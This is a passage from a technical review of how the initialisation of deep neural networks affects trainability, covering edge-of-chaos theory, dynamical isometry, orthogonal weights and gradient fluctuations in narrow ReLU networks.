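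Dropout separates the two scales. It sets a random selection of activations to zero during training, with a fresh selection for each input. For a single input, this acts like a larger weight variance, so there is still a setting at which the average gradient neither vanishes nor explodes. But two copies of the same input lose different activations and drift apart, so c = 1 is no longer a fixed point and ξ_c is finite everywhere. In the experiment, dropping just 1% of the activations limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, even near χ = 1, where very deep networks should train if only the size of the gradient mattered. ξ_c predicted the trainable region well, so the similarity between inputs was a better guide to trainability than the gradient norm.

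The result holds for some other architectures. *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (2018) derives the same ξ_c for convolutional networks and reports training 10,000-layer networks of this kind, using weights that were both critical and orthogonal. Pabari and Zhou found that the theory worked for arctan and softsign activations, which resemble tanh, but that networks with the logistic sigmoid were much harder to train.

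In the original experiment, Schoenholz and colleagues chose the learning rate by a grid search in factors of ten, but used one rate for all networks up to about 200 layers and another for deeper ones, regardless of weight variance. This puts networks with exploding gradients at a disadvantage, since they need much smaller steps. Later experiments suggest that the two sides of the boundary do differ. *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (2020) reports that adding layers ruins training much sooner in ordered networks than in chaotic ones, and that most ordered networks with 20 layers could not reach a low training loss.

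### Stable gradients, similar inputs

A critical network, with χ = 1, has an infinite depth scale and preserves very small differences between inputs on average, but larger differences still shrink. In a ReLU network, they shrink at units where one input gives a positive pre-activation and the other a negative one, because ReLU replaces the negative value with zero and so removes part of the difference.

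Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, give the rule for the angle θ between two inputs' activations in a very wide ReLU network with He's rule:

cos θ_(l+1) = (sin θ_l + (π − θ_l) cos θ_l)/π

Two perpendicular inputs are 71° apart after one layer, 29° after ten and about 5° after 100, when the cosine of the angle is 0.996. At large depth, 1 − cos θ falls like 1/l². The mean squared singular value stays at 1 throughout, so the average gradient gives no sign of this. (In networks of finite width, random fluctuations make the angle shrink faster still.)

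Jakub and Nica then trained 45 ReLU architectures ten times each on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Architectures with a smaller predicted angle at the output tended to have lower test accuracy. This is weak evidence at best, because each network trained for only one pass through the data at a default learning rate, and the architectures also differed in ways other than their angles.

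Critical tanh networks also make inputs more alike, but the rate depends on where they lie on the critical curve. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, writes ε for 1 − c and gives the approximate rule

ε_(l+1) = ε_l − κ ε_l²

where κ grows with q*, since larger signals reach the curved part of tanh. Suppose that κ is 0.1 and that two pairs of inputs start with ε = 0.2 and ε = 0.02. The ratio between them is 10 at first, about 4 after 100 layers and about 1.4 after 1,000, so the network gradually loses track of which pair was more alike. A smaller q* slows this down but makes the network more nearly linear. ReLU has no such choice, and Caesar estimated that it transmits between 1.3 and 4.6 times less information about input similarity than critical tanh networks.

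Two networks with χ = 1 can therefore train quite differently. Caesar trained tanh networks with 96 layers of 64 units on MNIST, using 100 networks for each initialisation and choosing each initialisation's learning rate from three values. With σ_w² = 1 and no biases, only 10 of the 100 networks reached 85% training accuracy within two passes through the data, compared with 88 at a point further along the critical curve, chosen to suit the depth. Both settings are critical in the infinite-width theory. However, the second also used a different variance in the first layer, and random fluctuations also matter in networks this narrow. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023), which studied how tanh saturates along the curve, similarly concluded that criticality is necessary but not sufficient for the best trainability.

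Inputs can become highly correlated without losing information, though. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) objects that papers in this field never define the "signal" that is supposed to propagate, and points out that adding a constant vector to all the data can change correlations completely. For example, adding (10, 10) to the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), whose cosine is 0.995, about the same as for the two inputs after 100 ReLU layers. Subtracting (10, 10) recovers the original vectors exactly.

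Thurn, Jefferson and Erdmenger (2024), in *Opening the Black Box*, measured the loss of information more directly. They trained small auxiliary networks to reconstruct the input image from each layer of an untrained tanh network, and recorded the layer beyond which the reconstructions got no worse because nothing specific to the input was left. For 100-layer networks on MNIST, most of them 784 units wide, this cutoff agreed well with the region where training succeeded. They chose the cutoff's threshold to give the best match, but the location of the critical point, around σ_w² = 1.76 for σ_b² = 0.05, depended little on it. Information disappeared within a few layers in the ordered phase and much more gradually in the chaotic phase, where they expect deeper networks to succeed if trained long enough.

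### Networks that train but do not generalise

Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, used the NTK to treat trainability and accuracy on new data separately. Their measure of trainability is the kernel's condition number, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, which limits the speed of training as long as the kernel stays constant. For new data, they calculated what the fully trained network would predict on test inputs:

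prediction = Θ_test,train Θ_train,train^−1 Y

where Y holds the training labels, shifted to average zero, and the two matrices hold the kernel between test and training inputs and among the training inputs. If this prediction tends to zero for every test input, the network has learned nothing that it can apply to new data. For m training examples and activation functions like tanh, they found the following behaviour as depth increases:

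| | Ordered, χ < 1 | Critical, χ = 1 | Chaotic, χ > 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient in early layers | vanishes exponentially | neither vanishes nor explodes exponentially | explodes exponentially |
| Condition number | grows exponentially | approaches (m + 2)/2 | approaches 1 |
| Largest workable learning rate | roughly constant | falls like 1/depth | falls exponentially |
| Predictions on new inputs | still depend on the data | shrink like 1/depth | shrink exponentially |

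In the ordered phase, all inputs produce nearly the same parameter gradient, so the network can quickly change its average output but takes exponentially long to learn the differences between examples. In the chaotic phase, each input's gradient is enormous compared with its overlap with any other input's gradient. The network can fit every training example separately, but doing so does not improve its predictions on new examples.

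The same calculation weakens the concern about ReLU. With He's rule, the kernel's condition number for m examples approaches (m + 3)/3 as depth increases, which is about 334 for 1,000 examples. Activations of different inputs become almost identical, but their parameter gradients do not, because the kernel's entry for two different inputs tends to a quarter of its entry for an input with itself. In this theory, depth harms predictions on new data, which shrink like 1/depth, but not the training loss.

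Xiao and colleagues tested the theory on convolutional networks of finite width, using 1,000 training images from CIFAR-10 and a grid of 20 weight variances and 20 depths. They set each network's learning rate to a tenth of its theoretical maximum. Deep in the chaotic phase, every network reached perfect training accuracy, but test accuracy was around 10%, the chance level for ten classes. In the ordered phase, training accuracy fell with depth while generalisation improved.

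This result differs from the limit of 6ξ_c, which applied on both sides of criticality, and much of the difference is probably due to the learning rate, which Xiao and colleagues tuned for each network and Schoenholz and colleagues did not. For networks with tuned learning rates, an exploding gradient therefore mainly means that the learning rate must be small. A vanishing gradient in the ordered phase is more serious because the kernel is also badly conditioned, which no single learning rate can fix.

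The theory is less secure for deep chaotic networks than the experiment might suggest. *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* found that the kernel of finite chaotic networks changes considerably during training, and more so with depth, so one cannot assume it stays constant. Xiao and colleagues also warn that their results may not hold for narrow networks or large learning rates. But the practical point doesn't depend on the kernel, because Philipp and colleagues had already trained deep tanh networks that fitted their data and failed to generalise.

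### Biased first guesses

If all inputs look alike to an untrained critical network, it should also give them nearly the same answer. Bassi, Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2026), in *When Bias Meets Trainability*, proved that this is so for wide networks, and that the best setting for training is therefore a strongly biased one. They compare two variances of an output unit. One is the variance, across random initialisations, of the unit's average output over the data. The other is its variance across inputs within a single network. For random, unrelated inputs, the ratio γ of the first to the second satisfies

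c = γ/(1 + γ)

so γ goes to infinity as the correlation c approaches 1. With two classes, the fraction of inputs that an untrained network assigns to the first class is Φ(√γ δ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and δ is a standard normal variable that differs between networks. For the 100-layer ReLU network described earlier, c = 0.996 gives a γ of roughly 280. About nine in ten such networks would put more than 99% of all inputs into a single class before training.

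Ordered networks start with the same bias toward one class, but their vanishing gradients make it persist. At criticality, training removes it early. Bassi and colleagues trained tanh networks on a two-class version of Fashion-MNIST, and the critical ones were the most biased at the start and the fastest to learn. Networks that began with balanced predictions were deep in the chaotic phase and performed poorly. Very short runs are therefore a risky way to compare settings, because some of the initial bias may remain.

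The bias also affects the gradient norm. In ReLU networks, the correlation between inputs tends to 1 in every phase, including the chaotic one, where the outputs also grow without bound. Under a classification loss, such outputs amount to complete certainty in the favoured class. Bassi and colleagues measured gradients class by class on a batch of CIFAR-10 images and found that, in the chaotic phase, those for the favoured class were numerically zero while those for the least favoured class exploded. The total norm reflects only the exploding gradients, so it does not show that images of the favoured class contribute nothing.

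## 200-layer networks with equal average gradients and different Jacobian spectra

The Jacobians of wide networks with χ = 1 have a mean squared singular value of 1, but their spectra can be very different. Comparing such networks shows whether the spread of the singular values affects training. One network can be initialised with Gaussian weights and the other with orthogonal weights. Researchers first made this comparison in networks without activation functions.

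### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another. It computes only linear functions, but training it is a nonlinear problem because the gradient of each weight depends on all the other layers. The network's input-output Jacobian is the product of the weight matrices and is the same for every input.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training dynamics for weights whose singular directions line up from one layer to the next. Such a network splits into independent chains with one weight per layer, like the chain in Sun's example. Let u be the product of the weights along a chain and s its target value. In a very deep network, gradient descent with small steps changes u at a rate proportional to

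L u² (s − u)

The sharpness grows in proportion to L, so the learning rate must shrink like 1/L, which cancels the advantage that the factor L would give deep networks. The starting value u_0 matters much more, because the learning time contains a term s/u_0. With a target of 1, reaching 0.99 takes about 19 times as many steps from u_0 = 0.01 as from u_0 = 0.5. Depth therefore does little harm as long as no direction starts out very weak.

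Orthogonal weights guarantee this because all the singular values of their product are 1, but Gaussian weights do not. When Saxe and colleagues computed the singular values of products of 1,000 × 1,000 Gaussian matrices, most of the values became vanishingly small and a few became very large as the number of factors grew.

They then trained linear networks with up to 100 layers on MNIST. For each depth they tried 20 learning rates, kept the fastest, and counted the steps until the training error fell below a fixed threshold. The number of steps did not depend on depth for orthogonal weights, but it grew with depth for independent random weights scaled to preserve the average length of gradients. (These random weights are described as Gaussian in the text and uniform in a figure caption, but large matrices of either kind have the same spectrum.) The gap was modest at about six layers, a typical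 depth for large applications at the time, and widened in deeper networks. This is unusually direct evidence about trainability because the experiment measured training error at tuned learning rates, and the average gradient was the same for both kinds of weights.

The paper also introduced the term dynamical isometry, but defined it more loosely than is now common. Under its definition, as many singular values as possible must lie in a small range around some constant, which need not be 1.

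Hu, Xiao and Pennington (2020), in *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks*, proved that the advantage of orthogonal weights lasts throughout training. If the width exceeds a threshold that does not depend on the depth L, and the learning rate is proportional to 1/L, each step removes a fixed fraction of the remaining loss, as in single-layer linear regression. The proof shows that the singular values of every partial product of layers stay within 10% of their initial values until training ends.

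With Gaussian weights, the width has to grow almost in proportion to the depth. In narrower networks, even with enormous learning rates, the loss is very likely to stay between 40% and 60% of the squared length of the targets for a number of steps that grows exponentially with a power of the depth. This happens because a long product of narrow Gaussian matrices is nearly always tiny, although its mean square is not. Hu and colleagues tested networks with 1 to 700 layers and 10 to 1,000 units per layer, and found a sharp boundary between those that trained and those that did not. The boundary lay along a constant width-to-depth ratio for Gaussian weights and at a nearly constant width for orthogonal weights.

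### The spectrum of a product of random matrices

In a network with activation functions, each layer multiplies the Jacobian by a weight matrix W and a diagonal matrix D of the activation function's slopes. Pennington and colleagues calculated the spectrum of the whole product using free probability, a branch of mathematics that applies to large random matrices.

The difficulty is that the singular values of two matrices do not determine those of their product. Suppose a matrix stretches one axis by 2 and shrinks the other to ½. Applying it twice gives factors of 4 and ¼, but rotating by 90° in between gives 1 and 1. The result depends on how the directions of the two matrices line up. If the matrices are very large and randomly oriented relative to each other, however, the alignment averages out, and the spectrum of the product depends only on the spectra of the factors. Mathematicians call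 such matrices freely independent. The calculation then has four steps:

1. For each factor, take the squared singular values λ, compute the averages m_k of λ^k, and collect them in the series M(z) = m_1/z + m_2/z² + ⋯
2. Find the inverse function M^−1 and form the S-transform, S(z) = (1 + z)/(z M^−1(z)).
3. Multiply the S-transforms of all the factors, which gives the S-transform of the product.
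4. Undo the second and first steps to recover the spectrum of the product.

The S-transform is 1/σ_w² for an orthogonal weight matrix and 1/(σ_w²(1 + z)) for a Gaussian one. If the activation function has slope 1 in a fraction p of the units and slope 0 in the rest, the S-transform of D is (1 + z)/(p + z).

Recovering the full spectrum takes some work, but the first two terms of each series are enough for the mean and the variance. If the squared singular values of a factor have mean m and variance v, then

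S(z) = (1/m)(1 − (v/m²) z + ⋯)

Multiplying such series multiplies their means and adds their relative variances v/m². Every layer therefore adds a fixed amount to the relative variance of the squared singular values of J. An orthogonal matrix adds 0 and a Gaussian matrix adds 1. The slopes add (1 − p)/p, because their squares have mean p and variance p(1 − p). At χ = 1 the mean for the whole network is 1, so the relative variance equals the variance.

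ReLU has p = ½ whatever the size of its inputs, so its slopes add 1 per layer. Hard-tanh is the identity between −1 and 1 and constant outside that range, so its p depends on q*, the variance at which the pre-activations settle. For example, p is 0.995 when q* is about 0.13. The table gives the variance and the largest singular value, for which Pennington and colleagues also derived formulas.

| Network with χ = 1 | Variance of squared singular values | Variance at L = 200 | Largest singular value at L = 200 |
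|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, orthogonal | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Linear, Gaussian | L | 200 | 23 |
| ReLU, orthogonal | L | 200 | 23 |
| ReLU, Gaussian | 2L | 400 | 33 |
| Hard-tanh with p = 0.995, orthogonal | L(1 − p)/p | 1 | 1.7 |
| Hard-tanh with p = 0.995, Gaussian | L/p | 201 | 23 |

ReLU networks have a widely spread Jacobian spectrum even with orthogonal weights. ReLU blocks half of the directions in every layer, so at least half of the singular values of J are zero, and a few very large ones have to make up the average. With hard-tanh and orthogonal weights, moving along the critical curve towards σ_w = 1 and σ_b = 0 lowers q* and raises p, which can make the variance arbitrarily small for any given depth. At p = 0.995, a network of 200 orthogonal layers has about the same spread as a single Gaussian matrix. Gaussian networks cannot reach such a small variance at this depth, because the weights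 alone add 1 per layer.

The slopes in D depend on the weights of earlier layers, so free independence is not obvious. Mathematicians have since proved it for wide networks with either kind of weights. The predicted spectra also closely matched those of simulated networks with 1,000 units per layer. *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2018) extended the analysis to more activation functions and found limiting spectra that stay concentrated around 1 even at infinite depth.

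### Training on CIFAR-10

Pennington and colleagues then trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, each with Gaussian and with orthogonal weights. All the networks had 200 layers of 400 units and χ = 1. The first kind used tanh with σ_w² = 1.05, the second used tanh with σ_w² = 2, and the third used ReLU with σ_w² = 2.

For smooth functions like tanh, the slopes add the relative variance of φ′², which depends on q*. The first network has a q* of about 0.026, and the second about 0.82. By the addition rule, the squared singular values then have the following variances:

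| Network | Orthogonal weights | Gaussian weights |
|---|---|---|
| tanh, σ_w² = 1.05 | 0.85 | 201 |
| tanh, σ_w² = 2 | 97 | 297 |
| ReLU, σ_w² = 2 | 200 | 400 |

The first row is the only one where the choice of weights determines whether the network is anywhere near isometry. Pennington and colleagues therefore expected orthogonal weights to help a lot there and very little in the other two rows.

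They trained each network for 100,000 steps on batches of 1,000 images and averaged the results over 30 random draws of the weights. They did this with four optimisers: stochastic gradient descent with and without momentum, and RMSProp and Adam, which both adapt the step size for each weight. For each combination, they searched a grid of learning rates spaced about 26% apart and chose the one that reached a threshold accuracy first.

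As expected, orthogonal weights clearly sped up the tanh network with σ_w² = 1.05 and made little difference to the others. That network also learned several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU networks. The networks ranked in the same order with all four optimisers, and in the most isometric case the choice between orthogonal and Gaussian weights mattered much more than the choice of optimiser.

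The learning curves show test accuracy, not training loss, but such large differences in how long the networks take to learn anything are hard to explain by generalisation alone. A more serious problem is that the three networks differ in more than their Jacobian spectra. Lowering q* also makes a tanh network better at keeping different inputs apart, which deep ReLU networks do poorly. The gap between tanh and ReLU could therefore come from the spectra or from how well the networks separate inputs.

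The comparison between Gaussian and orthogonal weights in the same tanh network is cleaner, because at infinite width both kinds of weights affect pairs of inputs in the same way. But these networks were only twice as wide as they were deep. For networks without biases at σ_w = 1, which is close to this setting, Combette and colleagues estimate that random errors in the correlation between two inputs grow like √(l/N) at layer l of a network of width N with Gaussian weights, but stay near 1/√N with orthogonal weights. For l = 200 and N = 400, these are about 0.7 and 0.05, so some of the benefit of orthogonal weights may come from the forward pass.

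Results on the neural tangent kernel also suggest that finite width matters. *On the Neural Tangent Kernel of Deep Networks with Orthogonal Initialization* (2020) shows that, in the limit of infinite width, orthogonal weights give a kernel that stays constant during training, as Gaussian weights do, and bring no significant improvement for nonlinear networks. Orthogonal weights did speed up training at large learning rates and depths, provided the activation functions operated in their nearly linear range. The low-q* tanh network meets these conditions.

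### Training time, and why exact isometry was not best

In a second set of experiments, Pennington and colleagues varied the depth L of orthogonal tanh networks with q* = 0.025 and measured how many steps of stochastic gradient descent they took to reach about 25% accuracy. The curves for different depths coincided when the learning rate was multiplied by L and the training time divided by √L. The best learning rate is therefore proportional to 1/L, and the number of steps at that rate grows like √L. A network four times as deep needs about twice as many steps, and each step takes about four times as much computation. This is slower than in orthogonal linear networks, where the number of steps does not grow with depth. Guessing gives 10% accuracy on this task, so 25% is a low threshold. The √L rule therefore describes the start of learning and may not hold later.

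At a depth of 200 layers, a smaller q* allowed a larger learning rate, which made training faster. Training time varied with depth and q* in much the same way as the largest singular value of J did.

A small positive q* worked better than q* = 0, even though the theory gives perfect isometry at zero. Pennington and colleagues tracked the singular values during training and found that isometry lasted for some time and was best preserved when q* started slightly above zero. The same starting value gave the fastest learning and the highest test accuracy.

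A likely drawback of exact isometry is that a tanh network becomes nearly linear as q* approaches zero, because tanh then acts almost like the identity. *Transforming Rank* (2026) describes this as a lack of expressivity and points out a different drawback of functions that resemble the absolute value. The absolute value has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere, so D only flips signs, and with orthogonal weights every singular value of J is exactly 1. But the function also folds the input space, which makes distinct inputs more and more alike. In a wide network, two perpendicular inputs have a cosine of 2/π, about 0.64, after one layer. The singular values of J do not reflect this, because the absolute value preserves the distance between inputs that are very close together.

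### Decay at the end of the critical curve

Perfect isometry at q* = 0 also depends on Pennington and colleagues' assumption that the pre-activations have variance q* in every layer, either because the inputs start at that value or because the network soon reaches it. Every layer then has the same distribution of slopes. Combette and colleagues dropped this assumption and studied the end of the critical curve, where there are no biases and σ_w = 1 (for functions with slope 1 at zero, such as tanh and sine). There the variance tends to q* = 0, but so slowly that its effect on the Jacobian never becomes negligible.

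The calculation is short for tanh. For small pre-activations, the variance and the layer factor follow

q^(l+1) ≈ q^l − 2(q^l)²,  χ_l ≈ 1 − 2q^l

The first relation gives q^l ≈ 1/(2l) at large depth, so χ_l ≈ 1 − 1/l. Each layer's factor tends to 1, but the product of the factors does not:

½ × ⅔ × ¾ × ⋯ × (L − 1)/L = 1/L

This product causes the 1/L decay in the mean squared singular value described earlier. The decay rules out strict isometry for any choice of weights, because the mean is the same whether or not the weights are orthogonal.

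Orthogonal weights do keep the relative spread of the squared singular values, their standard deviation divided by their mean, bounded at any depth. The slopes of layer l add about 8(q^l)², or 2/l², to the relative variance, and the sum of these terms converges. Gaussian weights add a further 1 per layer, so the relative spread grows like √L when there are as many outputs as hidden units. Combette and colleagues found the 1/L decay and the predicted spreads with both kinds of weights in single sine networks with 256 layers of 256 units. In a 64-layer Gaussian network of width 512, the smallest singular values approached the limits of numerical precision.

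The two analyses are compatible on most of the critical curve. When σ_b is above zero, the variance approaches q* exponentially. In the tanh network with σ_w² = 1.05, deviations from q* shrink by a factor of e about every 20 layers, so the variance in a 200-layer network is close to constant through most of its depth. This settling length is roughly 1/(2q*), so it becomes infinite at the end of the curve, where q* = 0. The assumption of constant variance fails there unless the inputs are tiny. If the pre-activations start with a small variance q^0, the mean squared singular value is approximately 1/(1 + 2q^0 L). For 200 layers, this is 0.83 if q^0 is 0.0005 and only 0.005 if q^0 is 0.5. With inputs of ordinary size, a network set to q* = 0 is therefore far from isometric, which may be another reason this setting was not the best in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

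A decay like 1/L is much milder than exponential vanishing and does not necessarily slow training. The gradient norm does not decay with it, and the neural tangent kernel can remain well conditioned, as Combette and colleagues stress. If all the singular values shrink together, backpropagation still preserves the relative sizes of the error's components.

In exchange, networks at the end of the curve keep inputs more distinct. Elsewhere on the curve, the correlation between any two inputs slowly approaches 1. At the end point, with tanh or sine, it tends to a value that depends on the inputs' initial similarity. Combette and colleagues found that this requires an activation function whose second derivative at zero is zero. Some other functions keep the average of the Jacobian from decaying, but networks that use them lose the information about initial similarity at large depth.

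### The number of outputs

The variances so far apply to a Jacobian with as many outputs as hidden units. The experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 had ten classes, so an output error has only ten components. Combette and colleagues included this in the calculation. For n_out outputs and hidden layers of width N, the relative variance with Gaussian weights is approximately

(n_out/N)(L + Σ_l v_l)

where v_l is the relative variance of the squared slopes in layer l. With orthogonal weights the L disappears. In a Gaussian linear network with 100 layers of 1,000 units, the standard deviation of the squared singular values is 10 times their mean for 1,000 outputs and about equal to it for ten. In measurements on sine networks, the spread was proportional to √(n_out/N), as the formula predicts, and its predicted rate of decay with depth was already visible with 16 outputs.

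For a fixed number of outputs, the spread vanishes as the width goes to infinity, whatever the weights. This helps to explain why orthogonal weights bring no significant gain in that limit. For the 200-layer tanh network with σ_w² = 1.05, counting only the ten class outputs reduces the relative variance, by the formula, from 201 to about 5 with Gaussian weights and from 0.85 to 0.02 with orthogonal weights. A difference remains, but it is far smaller than one would expect from the spectrum of the full 400 × 400 Jacobian.

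Gaussian weights slowed down the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues even though these also had ten outputs and were ten times as wide as they were deep. The likely reason is that the same matrices also carry the inputs forward, and the output dimension limits only the backward part of the problem. An uneven product of Gaussian matrices stretches some differences between images and nearly removes others, so the neural tangent kernel can be badly conditioned even if the ten-output Jacobian is not.

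### Preserving only some directions

The original definition of dynamical isometry required length to be preserved on as large a subspace as possible. *Deep Network Trainability via Persistent Subspace Orthogonality* (Massucco, Murari and Schönlieb, 2025) investigates how small that subspace can be. It requires vectors in some directions to keep their length through all the layers and puts no condition on the other directions.

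It is not enough for each layer to preserve some directions of its own. An orthogonal ReLU layer preserves every direction that involves only its active units, but the next layer may block those directions. Over many layers with independent weights, there is usually no direction left that all of them preserve. Massucco and colleagues avoid this by using the same orthogonal matrix Q throughout, so that each layer initially computes

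x ↦ Q^T ReLU(Qx)

Two such layers in a row compute the same function as one, because Q Q^T is the identity and a second ReLU leaves non-negative values unchanged. A 200-layer network therefore computes the same function at initialisation as a single layer. About half of the singular values of its Jacobian are 1 and the rest are 0, whatever the depth.

They trained networks of this form on MNIST, with 64 units per layer and five random seeds per setting, and compared them with two alternatives. One used independent orthogonal matrices in place of Q and Q^T, and the other used He initialisation for both matrices. The table gives the mean test accuracy.

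| Layers | He's rule | Independent orthogonal | Shared orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90.06% | 94.41% | 97.09% |
| 50 | 12.00% | 91.49% | 97.22% |
| 100 | 10.17% | 11.35% | 97.19% |
| 200 | 10.01% | 11.35% | 97.20% |

The shared matrix makes very deep ReLU networks trainable without isometry. The two alternatives are weak comparisons, though, because neither has χ = 1. With independent orthogonal matrices and no extra factor of √2, each layer halves the mean squared singular value, leaving about 10^−30 after 100 layers. He's rule doubles it at every layer, because the rule doubles the variance of both weight matrices in a layer that has only one ReLU. The average gradient is therefore enough to distinguish the network that trained at 100 layers from the two that did not. The table does not include a ReLU network with independent orthogonal weights and χ = 1.

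In another experiment, Massucco and colleagues varied the size of the preserved subspace in 100-layer networks of 64 units with absolute-value activations. When all the layers shared the subspace, training succeeded even when it was one-dimensional. The initial Jacobian of the hidden layers then has one singular value equal to 1 and 63 equal to 0, so it is far from full isometry. Training was unreliable when each layer was instead followed by a projection that removed some of the 64 coordinates, without keeping the surviving directions the same across layers. But here too, the average gradient differs. Removing ten coordinates at each of 100 layers reduces the mean squared singular value to about 4 × 10^−8, while a shared one-dimensional subspace keeps it at 1/64.

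Training does not constrain the weights to keep these special arrangements, so a network that transmits only one direction at initialisation can come to transmit others as it learns. MNIST is also a fairly easy task. The shared-matrix networks reached 96.72% accuracy with five layers and 97.20% with 200, so the extra layers did little harm but may not have helped much either.

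## Narrow, deep ReLU networks: average and typical gradients

In a very wide network, each layer multiplies the squared length of the error by approximately the layer factor χ for nearly every draw of the weights. In a narrow network, the multiplier varies randomly and equals χ only on average, and the deviations compound with depth. This is why the narrow Gaussian linear networks of Hu and colleagues failed to train. For ReLU networks under He's rule, a simple formula gives the size of the effect.

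Caesar illustrates the mechanism with layers that multiply a squared length by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average over many networks stays at 1 because a few networks have unusually many factors of 1.1. But a typical network has about as many factors of 1.1 as of 0.9, and each pair multiplies to 0.99, so after 200 layers its value is about 0.99^100, or 0.37.

### What each layer contributes

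Suppose that an error of length 1 passes back through a ReLU layer of n units, with Gaussian weights of variance 2/n. Multiplying by the transposed weight matrix gives n independent normal values of variance 2/n. The slopes of ReLU then keep the values at active units and set the others to zero. The squared length of the result is

R = (2/n)(a_1 z_1² + ⋯ + a_n z_n²)

where the z_i are standard normal variables and each a_i is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Since z_i² averages 1 and z_i⁴ averages 3, each term a_i z_i² has mean ½ and variance 3/2 − 1/4 = 5/4. R therefore has mean (2/n) × n × ½ = 1 and variance (4/n²) × n × 5/4 = 5/n. A linear layer that preserves the average would have a variance of 2/n, so the random pattern of active units adds the other 3/n.

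Hanin and Nica (2018) proved in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* that the a_i behave like independent coin flips, even though the pattern of active units depends on the weights. Changing the sign of all the weights and the bias that feed into a unit switches it between active and inactive, and both sign choices are equally likely if the weight and bias distributions are symmetric.

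To combine the layers, take logarithms. For small deviations, ln R is approximately (R − 1) − (R − 1)²/2, which has mean −5/(2n) and variance 5/n. Over L layers, the means and variances add up, so the log of the total squared factor is roughly normal with

mean −β/2 and variance β, where β = 5L/n

If the widths differ, β is five times the sum of their reciprocals. Hanin and Nica proved this for networks whose depth and width grow together. They followed a small change in the input forward through the network, but Caesar points out that a backpropagated error has the same distribution, because a random matrix and its transpose stretch random vectors by the same factors.

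The exponential of such a normal variable has a median of exp(−β/2) and a mean of exp(−β/2 + β/2) = 1. Most networks therefore have smaller gradients than the average, and the gap widens with depth. *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?* (Hanin, 2018) proved that the average is exactly independent of depth and hidden width under He's rule, so it can't be used to detect this gap. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) shows that the depth-to-width ratio L/n also sets the size of many other departures from infinite-width theory.

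### 200 layers of 100 units

With L = 200 and n = 100, β is 10. The median squared factor is exp(−5), about 0.007, so the error typically reaches the early layers with about 8% of its original length. Only about 6% of networks have a squared factor above 1. The 1% of networks with the largest factors account for about 80% of the average.

A measurement of one network is therefore a poor guide to another. In half of all pairs of independent draws, the squared factors differ by more than 20-fold. Averaging over many draws helps little, because a sample of a hundred networks will usually miss most of the rare ones that dominate the mean. The relative standard error of an ordinary average over m draws is √((e^β − 1)/m), while the standard error of the average of the logarithms is only √(β/m). The table gives the number of draws needed to reduce each error to 0.1 in a 200-layer network.

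| Width | β | Median squared factor | Range for 95% of networks | Draws, ordinary average | Draws, average of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.007 | 0.00001 to 3.3 | about 2 million | 1,000 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.001 to 6.6 | about 15,000 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.09 to 4.3 | about 170 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.5 to 1.8 | about 10 | 10 |

The exponential of the average log estimates the typical factor rather than the mean, but under He's rule the mean is already known from theory. A careful measurement should report the average log and its standard deviation across draws. Even at width 100, 100 draws are enough for an estimate within a factor of two. Using a larger batch of data doesn't replace taking more draws, because all the examples pass through the same weights.

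In very narrow networks, the log of the gradient norm may be undefined. At width 10, each layer has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having all its units inactive for a given input, which makes the gradient of every earlier layer exactly zero. Over 100 layers, this happens in about 9% of draws, which need to be counted separately.

### Uneven gradients within one network

The weight gradient of layer l depends on activations that have passed through l − 1 random layers and on an error propagated back through L − l. Its squared norm is therefore a product of roughly L random factors for every layer, and summing over the layers does not remove the fluctuations. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found that the average squared gradient of a single output with respect to all the parameters depends on depth but not on hidden width. The mean square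 of this squared gradient is about e^β times the square of its average, up to a constant factor. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, also found that finite width leaves this average unchanged for ReLU.

Hanin acknowledges that a larger learning rate would compensate if a draw shrank all gradients by the same factor, but identifies two other problems. Variation between draws makes it impossible to choose a good learning rate in advance. Variation within a single draw is worse, because no single rate then suits all the weights. Hanin proved that both kinds of variation grow exponentially with the sum of reciprocal widths. However, the measure of variation within a draw is itself an average over draws, so a few networks with huge Jacobians could dominate it.

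Comparing the first and last layers of the same network avoids this difficulty. The first layer's gradient depends on how the whole network scales the error as it passes backward, and the last layer's gradient depends on how the network scales the activations as they pass forward. These two factors share the same pattern of active units but are otherwise nearly independent. The same calculation as before shows that the log of the ratio between the two squared gradient norms has mean zero and variance of about 8L/n. For 200 layers of 100 units, the variance is about 16, so the squared norms differ by a factor of 15 or more in about half of all such networks. A shared learning rate will then be too small for one end of the network or too large for the other.

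### Do the fluctuations slow training?

Hanin and Rolnick (2018), in *How to Start Training*, tested whether the sum of reciprocal widths predicts how soon a network begins to learn. They trained narrow ReLU networks on MNIST under He's rule and counted the passes through the data needed to reach 20% test accuracy, averaging over 100 runs per architecture. Some networks alternated between layers of 30 and 10 units, some had all the 30-unit layers first, some had all the 10-unit layers first, and some had 15 units in every layer. All four designs have the same sum at a given depth, since 1/30 + 1/10 = 1/15 + 1/15, and they needed about the same number of passes. Networks with 20 units per layer, which have a smaller sum, needed fewer passes at every depth.

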